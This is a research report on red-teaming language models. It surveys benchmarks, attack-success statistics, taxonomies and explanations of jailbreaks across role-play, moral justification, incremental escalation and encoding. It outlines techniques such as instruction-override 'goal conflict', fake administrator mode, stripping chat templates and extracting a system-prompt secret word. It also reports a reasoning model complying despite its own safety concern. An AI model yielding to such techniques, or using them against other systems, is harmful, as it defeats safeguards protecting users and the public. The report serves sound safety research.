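# Red-teaming language models with role-play, moral licensing, incrementalisation and technical obfuscation

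## What does a red-teaming framework test?

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail so that its makers can find and fix its weak points. With large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, red teams mostly look for cases where the model complies with a request that its developer's policy forbids, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon. Current models usually refuse such a request when a user makes it plainly. A red-teaming framework is a repeatable procedure for testing whether they still refuse when the same request arrives in another form.

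A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would refuse if asked directly. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) defines this formally. Let f be the target model (the model under test), x the direct request and x′ the altered one. Then x′ is a jailbreak if f(x′) is in the set of unsafe responses and f(x) is not. If the model already complies with the direct request, there is no refusal to get around, and the test has found a simpler gap in safety training.

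### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming dates from the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024). A red team played the adversary and tried to compromise a system, while a blue team defended it and fixed the gaps. Cybersecurity and airport security later adopted the method, followed by AI developers. Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to running existing tests on software, and red-teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them. The distinction has since become less clear, because several groups now package red-team attacks as standard benchmarks.

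Much of the early red teaming of LLMs happened in public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who were doing this kind of work in December 2022 and January 2023. The participants had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others suggested alchemy or spellcasting. The researchers chose "LLM red teaming" and gave it five traits. It seeks out a model's limits, has no malicious purpose, is done by hand, depends on people sharing what they find, and calls for an "alchemist mindset", a readiness to mix things and watch what happens without a theory of why it works. Curiosity and fun were the main motives, with some concern about harm.

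The absence of malice partly reflects whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, since they recruited people who published their attempts openly and then others whom those people recommended. They also deliberately excluded automated attacks, but "red-teaming" now covers attacks by programs as well as by people.

### How developers train a model to refuse

An LLM is first pre-trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it language and general knowledge but no policy on which requests to decline. Developers add that policy afterwards, usually by more than one method.

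In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y. They then adjust the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. This makes the desired responses more likely. Most of the pairs match an ordinary question with a helpful answer, and the rest match a harmful prompt with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a refusal share of about 5 percent was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95 percent of harmful prompts.

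In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the LLM towards responses with a high predicted reward. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, combined this with fine-tuning on demonstrations (*RISA*, 2026). Other developers have the model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then train it on the revisions.

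All these methods teach by example, so a model can learn to respond to an example's wording instead of its meaning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for linguistic cues in the training data that come to elicit refusals. It argues that models pick up harmless cues along with harmful ones, and then refuse innocent requests that contain them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) likewise warns that current training can leave models dependent on shallow cues instead of differences in meaning. Both papers are about excessive refusal, but the same mechanism could plausibly cause the opposite error, although neither sets out to prove this. If refusal depends partly on wording, a model may answer a harmful request that is phrased in an unfamiliar way. A model's refusal of a direct request is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the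 same request in other forms.

Changing the training method does not seem to remove the problem. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three. These models are small, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

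### The parts of a framework

Most red-teaming frameworks have the same basic structure, though their details vary considerably. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out this structure formally. One example is a public benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark step by step.

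The procedure begins with a list of forbidden behaviours, usually written as plain requests, or "base prompts". The MLCommons benchmark has 1,200 of them in twelve categories, including privacy violations, violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. Whoever writes the list decides what counts as harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, all with a background in computer science and most of them doctoral students. Ten reused existing datasets and generally adopted their definitions of harm. Participants rarely challenged these definitions, though one removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because its labels did not match his understanding of the law.

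Next, an attacker transforms each base prompt P into a new prompt P′. The attacker may be a person, a program that applies stock changes, or another language model. In the MLCommons benchmark, a program applies every tactic to every base prompt so that all tactics and topics count equally. Human red-teamers are more selective. Twenty of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed saw their work as a search through an endless space of possible prompts, and the skill as exploring it widely without repeating themselves.

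The target model then receives P′ and responds. "Target" here includes the trained model and its settings. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the degree of randomness in the output and the limit on its length can all affect the response, so Chouldechova and colleagues include such settings in their description of the system under test.

A judge reads the response alongside the original base prompt and decides whether the target complied. Human judges are slow, and one interviewee's competition produced more than 2 million chats, so most large frameworks use a language model with a written rubric. The decision is often difficult because a response may open with a refusal and then supply the material anyway, or give instructions that are wrong and would harm nobody. Practitioners disagree about whether wrong instructions count as a successful attack. Goel and colleagues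 tested their judge on responses with known labels. It passed 17.1 percent of the violating responses as safe and flagged 29.7 percent of the safe ones as violations, which they consider too inaccurate for a full release of the benchmark.

The last step is to report a number, normally the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = cases in which the judge finds that the target complied ÷ all cases tried

If a red team tries 1,000 attack prompts and the judge finds compliance in 150, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15 percent. Some works instead report the share of attacks that the target withstood. ASRs are hard to compare across frameworks that use different prompt lists, judges or counting rules.

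Goel and colleagues ran 39 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, through this procedure. The judge rated 79.89 percent of responses safe on the base prompts and 60.07 percent on the transformed ones, and no model scored better under attack than without it. The failure rate rose from about 20 percent to about 40, and only that increase should be attributed to the attacks. The benchmark's headline figure is therefore the difference between the two scores, which its developers call the resilience gap. The gap is still an estimate, given how fallible the judge is.

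### A change of input with the same right answer

A red team creates what machine learning calls a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it later receives. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting an input x, and p(y | x) the probability that y is the correct response to it. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) formally defines covariate shift as the case where p(x) differs between training and use while p(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The program has never seen a drawn cat, but the correct label for one is still "cat".

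*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) explains that a model can fail even when the right answer has not changed, because only some features of the input may have a stable link to the answer and the model may have come to rely on others. For refusal, the harmful aim should decide the answer, whatever the language, setting or tone. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, describe a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the surface form of a request changes but its intent does not, and the model's output moves away from refusal.

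The test depends on the aim staying the same when the wording changes, and a tester has to defend that assumption case by case. Han and colleagues give the example of a request for fraud material reworded as a request for film dialogue, and they count refusal as the right response to both. A reader could object that a scene about a swindle differs from a script for committing one. If the objection holds, the correct response has changed with the wording, and a model that writes the scene has not failed.

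Distribution shifts also differ in origin. A natural shift happens without a tester, for example when new users bring new slang or subjects. In an induced shift, a tester deliberately changes the input while keeping the harmful aim fixed, and every transformation in a red-teaming framework is an attempt at this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions, some with deliberately altered images and some with unaltered images from new sources. Robustness to the alterations was at best a weak predictor of robustness to the natural shifts. Image classifiers from 2020 are very different from chatbots, so this result doesn't establish the same for LLMs, but it is a reason for caution about ecological validity, the degree to which test conditions resemble those in which the behaviour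 matters.

### Single messages, conversations and attackers that adapt

A single-turn test consists of one message and one response. In a multi-turn test, the attacker holds a conversation and can build on the target's earlier responses. Single-turn tests are cheaper, easier to standardise and much more common. In the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 19 of the 22 practitioners worked only with single-turn tests, and the MLCommons benchmark also uses only single-turn tests.

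Results from single-turn tests are a poor guide to results from conversations, and vice versa. Cisco tested 15 proprietary models in both formats in 2026. The attack success rate (ASR) for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10 percent in single-turn tests to 73.35 percent in conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points. The difference exceeded 15 points for eight of the 15 models. Cisco used the same test software and prompts for every model, which makes the contrast between models more credible. However, Cisco is a security vendor reporting its own study, and newer models have since replaced several of those it tested.

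Frameworks also differ in whether the attacker reacts to the target. A fixed prompt set gives every model the same questions, which makes comparison easier, but a developer can train a model on those prompts, or similar ones, and raise its score without improving much else. An adaptive attacker changes its prompts based on the target's responses. Early attackers did this by hand; *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) traces the move to automated systems in which one language model writes prompts for another and refines them over several rounds. Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each target, with the judge's score as the reward, because defences that withstand a fixed set often fail against an attacker that learns.

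The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and only two resisted every attack it tried.

This report groups the transformations into four working families, though published taxonomies divide them differently. Role-play places the request inside a persona, a story or a simulated setting. Moral licensing surrounds the request with a moral credential or justification. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to the claim that earlier good conduct makes later bad conduct more likely. Incrementalisation splits the request into steps that each look acceptable alone. Technical obfuscation hides the content of the request in an encoding, a code format, a rare language or specialist wording.

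## What are the four families of attack?

The four families differ in what they change about a request. Role-play changes who appears to be speaking and in what setting. Moral licensing changes how moral the act, or the person who wants it done, appears. Incrementalisation spreads the request over time, and technical obfuscation changes its written form.

### Where each family begins and ends

In role-play, a tester may tell the model to answer as a fictional character or may adopt a persona themselves, such as a novelist. False job titles are hard to classify. Claiming to be a nurse counts as role-play because it changes the apparent speaker, but any effect may come from the authority or good intentions that people associate with nurses.

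Moral licensing in the strict psychological sense depends on earlier good conduct, so a test of it on a language model would have to establish such conduct, by either the user or the model, before making the request. The closest work on language models concerns moral justification, the claim that a good end requires a harmful act, which does not depend on earlier conduct. For example, *Moral Combat* (2026) studies harmful requests reframed as virtuous. Both techniques belong in this family because they change how moral the request appears, but evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

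Incrementalisation can take place across a conversation or inside a single message that contains several fragments for the model to reassemble. Repeating the same request over five turns does not count, because the attacker has not divided the request. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversational jailbreaks, makes the same distinction in its labels. All 10,389 of its attacks run for two to six turns, but it labels only 5,796, about 56 percent, as multi-turn escalation.

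Specialist wording is a borderline case of technical obfuscation. A chemist, and probably the model, can easily read a request written in chemists' terms, so the wording hides less than a cipher does. It still belongs in this family because a model that relies on everyday wording to recognise harmful requests might not refuse one written this way.

### One secret word, four approaches

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. One of the nine tasks, a harmless one, was to make the model reveal a word that its system prompt instructed it to keep secret.

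A tester using role-play would set the question inside a story whose characters have a reason to mention the word. A tester using moral licensing would describe a record of guarding the secret, or a benefit that only revealing it could bring. A tester using incrementalisation would ask a series of small questions about the word, none of which reveals it alone. A tester using technical obfuscation would put the question, or ask for the answer, in a notation that obscures the word.

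The right response is a refusal in all four cases, and the result is easier to judge than most because a judge can compare the response with a known word. The example differs from a dangerous request because only the system prompt makes the word secret. Nothing in the model's safety training concerns it, so a model that reveals the word may still refuse to help with a weapon. For the same reason, Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, would class the example as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. They reserve "jailbreak" for attacks on safety training, a narrower definition than the one used above. Giarrusso and colleagues also treated the secret-word task differently from the harmful ones, leaving it out of a later experiment on detecting attacks because they considered malicious intent subjective in such cases.

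### How published taxonomies divide the same ground

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies and labelling schemes and found that they sort attacks by different properties. Some use the attacker's goal, some use the route the text takes to the model (a user's message, a web page, an email), and others use the method the attacker used to find the wording. Two schemes can therefore both describe the same attack correctly without sharing any labels.

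Schemes that sort by mechanism are easier to compare with the four families. Giarrusso and colleagues built seven families from the earlier literature and what their students tried. Song and colleagues also arrived at seven, by consolidating existing labels and having OpenAI's GPT-5 summarise them. *Adversarial Prompting Framework for AI Safety Assessment* (Bhatnagar, Banerjee and Chatterjee, 2026) arranges attacks in five levels of increasing sophistication. Damianakis and Psounis propose six classes, each named after the part of the attacker's text that influences the model.

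| Working family | Giarrusso and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Bhatnagar and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Role and scene manipulation | Contextual role-playing | The situation (world or role) |
| Moral licensing | No category; nearest are parts of persuasion and of impersonation | No category; nearest are parts of role and scene manipulation and of framing, authority and emotional pressure | No category | No separate class; nearest is the reason to comply |
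| Incrementalisation | Split between data poisoning and cognitive overload | Multi-turn escalation | Multi-step instruction sequences | No class; turn structure counts as delivery |
| Technical obfuscation | Encoding and obfuscation | Obfuscation and encoding | Encoding and obfuscation | Legibility to inspection |
| Outside the four | Privilege escalation; goal conflict; the rest of persuasion, cognitive overload and data poisoning | Output format; logical exploits; injection and mandates; the rest of framing, authority and emotional pressure | Direct requests; combined techniques | The instruction itself; the apparent source; the form of the response |

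Role-play and technical obfuscation each have a clear counterpart in every column, but their boundaries differ between columns. Giarrusso and colleagues classify a request hidden in a code comment as obfuscation, but a request for code that would do the harm as cognitive overload. They also classify an appeal to academic research as impersonation, even if nobody in the prompt plays a role.

Incrementalisation is harder to trace. Giarrusso and colleagues classify gradual escalation over several turns under "data poisoning" and splitting a request into fragments under "cognitive overload". Elsewhere, "data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the MLCommons benchmark described earlier, excludes data poisoning and other attacks on training. It also excludes multi-turn attacks,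 so its results contain no incrementalisation across turns.

No scheme in the table has a category for moral licensing. The closest match is a type of persuasion that Giarrusso and colleagues describe, which relies on emotion, praise or references to past cooperation. The cooperation in question is the model's earlier help, whereas a licensing argument would need to refer to somebody's past good behaviour.

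No published framework appears to name all four families. Bhatnagar and colleagues name three. *ARES* (2026), a system for finding and repairing safety failures, comes closer in content, since its twelve tactics cover role-playing and identity, gradual escalation, technical manipulation and moral appeal. But it lists moral appeal under "emotional manipulation", alongside empathy, guilt and fear, and its "technical manipulation" means exploiting patterns in prompts or systems, which need not involve obfuscation. This report uses the four-part grouping to organise evidence, but it is not an established classification.

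The table also raises a doubt about whether the four families belong on one list. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately leave out the division of an attack into turns, and they label each turn separately. They treat incrementalisation as a way of delivering an attack, which can itself use role-play, moral argument or obfuscation. This is a fair criticism of the grouping, but labelling turn by turn has a serious drawback. If every step looks acceptable alone, the labels will miss what makes the sequence harmful. Giarrusso and colleagues make a similar point about labels based on harm, which reveal little about the intermediate steps because the intent is distributed across the conversation. It seems reasonable to keep incrementalisation as a family, provided that nobody treats it as an alternative to the other three.

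### What the four families leave out

The largest omission is what Giarrusso and colleagues call goal conflict. The attacker gives the model a competing instruction, such as an order to disregard earlier rules or never to refuse, without changing the setting or form of the request. In privilege escalation, a related tactic, the attacker pretends the model is running in administrator mode. This resembles role-play, but the pretence is about rank and permission. Cognitive overload buries the request among distracting tasks or in a very long prompt. Other attacks fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, plant a false premise, or pressure the model with urgency, threats or claims of expert authority.

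In an automated attack, a program can search for strings of characters that make a model comply, and these strings may mean nothing to a human reader. Giarrusso and colleagues count attacks that rely mainly on such strings separately from their seven families. *BELLS-O* (2026), which evaluates programs that screen prompts for jailbreaks, excludes prompts produced by an optimising program because they are tied to the model used to find them.

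These omissions matter much more in some collections than in others. Goal conflict appears in 624 of the 1,364 conversations from Rome, or 46 percent, and only impersonation is more common, with 696. Participants in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) wrote 726 attack prompts, half of them involving images. The labels for ignoring instructions, suppressing refusals and priming the response account for 268 of these, slightly more than the 254 under role-play. In MultiBreak, by contrast, output format, injection and logical exploits together make up less than 7 percent of the labels.

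MultiBreak's low figure is weak evidence about attackers in general. Language models wrote most of its prompts, and Song and colleagues kept those that succeeded against their test models, so the proportions depend on how the prompts were generated and selected as well as on the range of possible attacks. Technical obfuscation, for example, accounts for 34 of MultiBreak's 10,389 attacks and 139 of the 1,364 conversations from Rome. Neither collection can show how common any family is among people who intend harm.

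### Why labels overlap

Giarrusso and colleagues let annotators attach several labels to a conversation, and most conversations received more than one. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, an average of about 1.7 per conversation, including the 110 conversations that used no technique. Damianakis and Psounis found a similar pattern in prompt injection when they labelled thousands of the 444,498 distinct attack instructions they had gathered from twenty public datasets. Attacks usually combined several techniques, drawn from only a few mechanisms.

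Part of the explanation is that an attacker who wants a result has no reason to keep to one method. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, class the "Do Anything Now" prompts that circulated among early ChatGPT users as a combination of fictional framing and goal conflict, though the prompts are often cited as role-play.

The categories also overlap because they describe different aspects of a request. A single sentence can give a speaker a role, a good motive and a technical vocabulary, and three labels would then be correct. Explanations of why the attacks work overlap too. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) explain role-play jailbreaks through moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of how people set aside their own moral standards. If they are right, some role-play works for reasons that the four-part grouping assigns to the moral family.

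Labelling methods can add to the confusion. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) generates attacks from the viewpoint of different imagined users, and many of its prompts opened with similar descriptions of a person. Because of these openings, an automatic classifier labelled 20 to 25 percent of the prompts as role-play, which was too many. The researchers inspected the results by hand and rewrote the classifier's instructions. This improved the labels, but it also raised the share of role-play measured for a rival attack method, although only the labelling had changed. Their reference examples for role-play also include moral pressure and the substitution of harmless words for sensitive ones, so the label covers material from three of the four families.

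Even a capable model has trouble reproducing the labels that people assign. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. With their taxonomy in its instructions, it recognised 78 percent. They then included the model's earlier replies and asked which techniques were used. At the level of the seven families, GPT-5 recovered on average 26 percent of the human labels with the taxonomy and 22 percent without it. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and a newer model might do better, but these results suggest that recognising an attack is much easier than identifying its type.

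This doesn't make the categories arbitrary. Damianakis and Psounis used a separate model to represent each attack by how it was built rather than what it asked for, then grouped these representations without using the attacks' labels. The match between the groups and their taxonomy was about halfway between chance and perfect. So the text of an attack contains some information about how it was built, but not enough to sort every attack cleanly.

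### One label or several

Some frameworks prohibit overlap between categories. MLCommons (2026) requires every attack prompt to map to exactly one category at the lowest level of its taxonomy. This rule is useful for a benchmark because different teams can reproduce the classification and designers can balance the number of attacks in each category. However, the classification doesn't record any secondary technique that a prompt uses.

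*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* lists only 10 of its 726 prompts as combinations, all under "Other". The students in Rome held conversations, which make it easier to mix techniques than a single prompt does, so some of the difference is probably real. But much of it may come from how the two teams recorded their attacks. MultiBreak has 10,393 labels for 10,389 attacks, almost exactly one each, and each human-written conversation in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) has one associated tactic.

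Broad categories also hide combinations of techniques. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025) defines "request framing" to include fictional, urgent and emotionally charged scenarios. *BELLS-O* groups personas, appeals to authority and hypothetical framing under "cognitive and psychological hacking". A result for either category could come entirely from role-play or hardly at all from it.

Multiple labels preserve more information, but they make the results for any one family harder to interpret. Let S be a successful attack, R the presence of role-play and G the presence of goal conflict. The success rate reported for role-play is then a weighted average:

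P(S | R) = P(G | R) × P(S | R and G) + P(not G | R) × P(S | R without G)

Suppose that 100 conversations contain role-play, and that 80 of them also contain goal conflict. If 16 of those 80 succeed, along with 1 of the other 20, the reported success rate for role-play is 17 percent, but the rate for role-play without goal conflict is 5 percent. Labels overlap in real collections too. In the data from Rome, 185 conversations succeeded, but the successes listed under the seven families add up to 311, because a successful conversation with three labels is counted under all three.

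Even when a technique appears in many attacks, there can be little evidence about how it works on its own. Giarrusso and colleagues recorded role-play in the narrow sense, where the model adopts a character, 331 times as part of a combined attack. The three techniques that students most often used alone appeared 51, 41 and 36 times. Role-play was not among them, so students used it alone at most 36 times.

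A stronger test would apply each family of attack to the same base prompts, alone and in combination. With four families, that gives 16 conditions, including one with no attack and 11 with two or more families. Such a test could show whether moral justification adds anything to a fictional setting, or whether a series of small steps works only when each step also has a cover story. Without those comparisons, readers can't tell from a success rate labelled "role-play" how much the role-play contributed, if anything.

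## Why can a change of setting or wording weaken refusal?

All four families of techniques keep the harmful aim of a request, yet a model that refused the direct request often complies with the altered one. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but much of the evidence is indirect because the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their training data or model parameters.

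### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that later researchers still use. The first is competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would conflict with the first two goals. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Pre-training uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model can learn to read an encoding without ever having seen an example of a refusal in that encoding.

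Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on models current in early 2023, using 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own red-teaming, and labelled the responses by hand. To check for competing objectives, they changed single details of an attack. One attack required the model to begin its reply agreeably, and GPT-4 complied with 22 percent of the prompts. It complied with 6 percent when the required opening was a neutral greeting, and with 3 percent when there was no attack. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 complied with 25 percent of those prompts, and with none when the researchers reversed the rules. These comparisons are good evidence that pressure against refusing matters, although on 32 prompts the gap between 22 and 6 percent is only five prompts.

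The clearest evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with the more capable GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read requests in a common text encoding. It complied with 3 percent of them, and 91 percent of its responses were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with 34 percent. However, GPT-4 was not more vulnerable to every attack. The most successful role-play prompt worked on 75 percent of requests to GPT-4, compared with 97 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

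Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not remove either problem. They point to the training objective of InstructGPT, which they describe as the basis of GPT-4. In simplified form, training maximises:

reward from human preferences − β × distance from the earlier model + γ × fit to ordinary text

The weights β and γ preserve general ability, and training has to trade that ability against safety whatever the model's size. Mismatched generalisation may even get worse with scale, since safety training has to cover each new ability. *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* concludes that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The argument shows that a conflict can persist as models grow, but its effect in a given model still has to be measured.

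### Which explanation fits which family

Mismatched generalisation fits technical obfuscation best, and the encoding result supports it directly. Role-play is usually attributed to competing objectives, because refusing would break the character the model was told to play. Moral justification also seems to fit competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) illustrates competing objectives with a harmful request posed as an educational enquiry, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies educational and research framings the same way. Neither paper concerns earlier good conduct, so the match is a conjecture for moral licensing in the strict sense.

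Incrementalisation may involve both. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) argues that a model's training to follow instructions from turn to turn competes with its safety training, which at the time contained few long conversations.

The explanations match the families of attack less closely than this suggests. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained its model Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Of four popular role-play prompts, three never worked on it and one worked on 9 percent of requests. If that training was enough to stop these attacks, other models were probably vulnerable partly because they lacked it. That would be mismatched generalisation, although researchers most often explain role-play attacks by competing objectives.

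Peláez-González and colleagues try to make the explanations more exact by describing each as a region of text. Competing objectives covers responses that count as both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalisation covers material that was in the pre-training data but not in the safety data. They add a region called lack of robustness, where safety examples exist but are too sparse, and a category for attacks that exploit several weaknesses at once. An outside tester who cannot see the training data cannot tell whether safety examples are sparse or absent.

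### Does safety training work only in local regions?

In *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that safety training creates only local "safety regions", and that outside them a model reverts to what it learned in pre-training.

Let X be the set of inputs that safety training covers, and P₀(y | x) the probability that the pre-trained model gives response y to input x. Let A(x, y) be the effect of safety training, and D(x, y) a penalty, with weight γ, that keeps the model close to its earlier state. Up to a scaling factor, their central theorem gives the trained model's probabilities as:

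- P₀(y | x) × exp(A(x, y) − γD(x, y)), if x is in X
- P₀(y | x) × exp(−γD(x, y)), if x is outside X

The safety term A disappears outside X. As evidence, Lian and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) across 300 harmful requests of 100 percent on 19 of 23 open models and 79 to 99 percent on the other four.

We can learn little about the four families from these figures, because Lian and colleagues left the request in plain words and removed the chat template. A chat model receives its input in this template, which uses hidden markers to separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. Lian and colleagues mention other possible shifts, but the experiments they describe rely on removing the template. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also remove it. A user of a commercial chatbot normally can't, because, as Peláez-González and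 colleagues explain, the user controls only the text of their own messages.

The headline figure also needs a baseline, because several of the 23 models already complied with most plain requests. Zephyr 7B, which had no safety training, complied with 84.5 percent of them, and SOLAR 10.7B with 79.5 percent. The procedure also tried different versions of a request until the judge rated a response harmful or the attempts ran out, which raises the ASR of any method.

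Lian and colleagues' comparison tests are hard to reconcile with the theorem. They tested the plain request and 14 other attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Thirteen of these 15 methods had an ASR below 8 percent, and the highest reached 19.67 percent. Many of the attacks use strange or heavily altered text, which safety training is unlikely to have covered in full. If the safety term vanished outside the training examples, most of these attacks should have worked. They may have failed because safety training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every input, so its effect can spread well beyond the examples.

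Refusal tends to weaken as inputs become less like the examples used in safety training. How much it weakens depends on the model and the kind of change. The chat template is one of the cues that support refusal.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Attacks often transfer, meaning a prompt written for one model also works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when this happens in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, and collected ten responses to each prompt. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1. An attack's strength on the first model was its average score, and the attack counted as a success on the second model if its best response scored at least 0.5.

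They then compared how the models represent ordinary text. Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, and prompts with similar lists are neighbours. For 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in both models and calculated:

similarity = neighbour pairs that appear in both models ÷ neighbour pairs that appear in at least one

When two models were very similar by this measure, an attack's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

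Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not merely a shortage of safety examples. Similar models often come from the same developer and share safety data, so shared gaps in that data could also explain why jailbreaks transfer between them. A further experiment partly addresses this possibility. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts only, the similarity of their representations and the transfer of jailbreaks between them both increased. The imitating model was never trained on the other's responses to harmful requests, so shared safety examples can't explain the increase. The result is still compatible with mismatched generalisation, since two models that represent text alike may also fail to extend their safety training to the same inputs.

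*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation based on training data. Some prompts would tend to be followed by harmful text in ordinary language, and these should work on many models because most models learn from much the same text. Other prompts exploit quirks of a single model's parameters and should rarely transfer to other models. In a test with attacks on Llama 3 8B, fluent prompts written by another language model transferred to five further models more often than optimised strings or random alterations did.

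On this account, attacks from the four families should transfer fairly well between models, apart from encodings that a weaker model can't read. But targeted training can block these attacks. The role-play prompt that succeeded on 97 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 percent of requests to GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3.

### Do models learn only shallow norms?

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. The philosopher Millière discusses such competing objectives in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. He explains what a good response to a conflict looks like using W. D. Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty, which counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed, and what a person ought to do all things considered. For example, a promise creates a prima facie duty, but preventing a serious accident can outweigh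 it.

Fraudsters who trick employees into giving away access use urgency, authority and stress to make them less likely to weigh their duties carefully. People can still stop and deliberate, and training helps them do it. Millière argues that preference training gives models no comparable ability. It reinforces certain responses to certain kinds of prompt, so when these learned tendencies conflict, the outcome depends on which one the wording activates more strongly. Developers can patch each new attack, but the next one will exploit the same weakness.

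If this is right, role-play and moral justification should be harder to fix than technical tricks. Millière accepts that other attacks would remain even if models could deliberate, but he thinks most of them are easier to stop. A separate classifier can detect meaningless strings, for instance, but a request with a plausible moral reason looks much like a legitimate one.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are an obvious test of the argument. OpenAI's o1 did better than its predecessor GPT-4o on a standard jailbreak benchmark, but 28 percent of attacks with the most effective techniques still succeeded. Millière also reports cases in which DeepSeek's R1 raised a safety concern in its written reasoning and then complied anyway. He concludes that genuine deliberation requires a model to notice a conflict, weigh the norms, resolve the conflict on principle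 and act on the result. The R1 cases are a few chosen examples, so they show that a model can comply despite a concern in its own reasoning, but not how often this happens. Both o1 and R1 are also now old.

Millière considers the objection that people also fall for manipulation despite their ability to deliberate. He replies that they mostly do so when something prevents them from deliberating, and that highly trained officials are very hard to deceive. This is plausible, but the psychological research he draws on concerns people. To show that people resist manipulation better than models do, researchers would have to test both on the same attacks.

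Another objection is that developers could alter a model's internal workings directly, so that harmful content triggers an interruption without any deliberation. Millière answers that attackers can get around these defences too, and that the defences sharply increase refusals of harmless requests.

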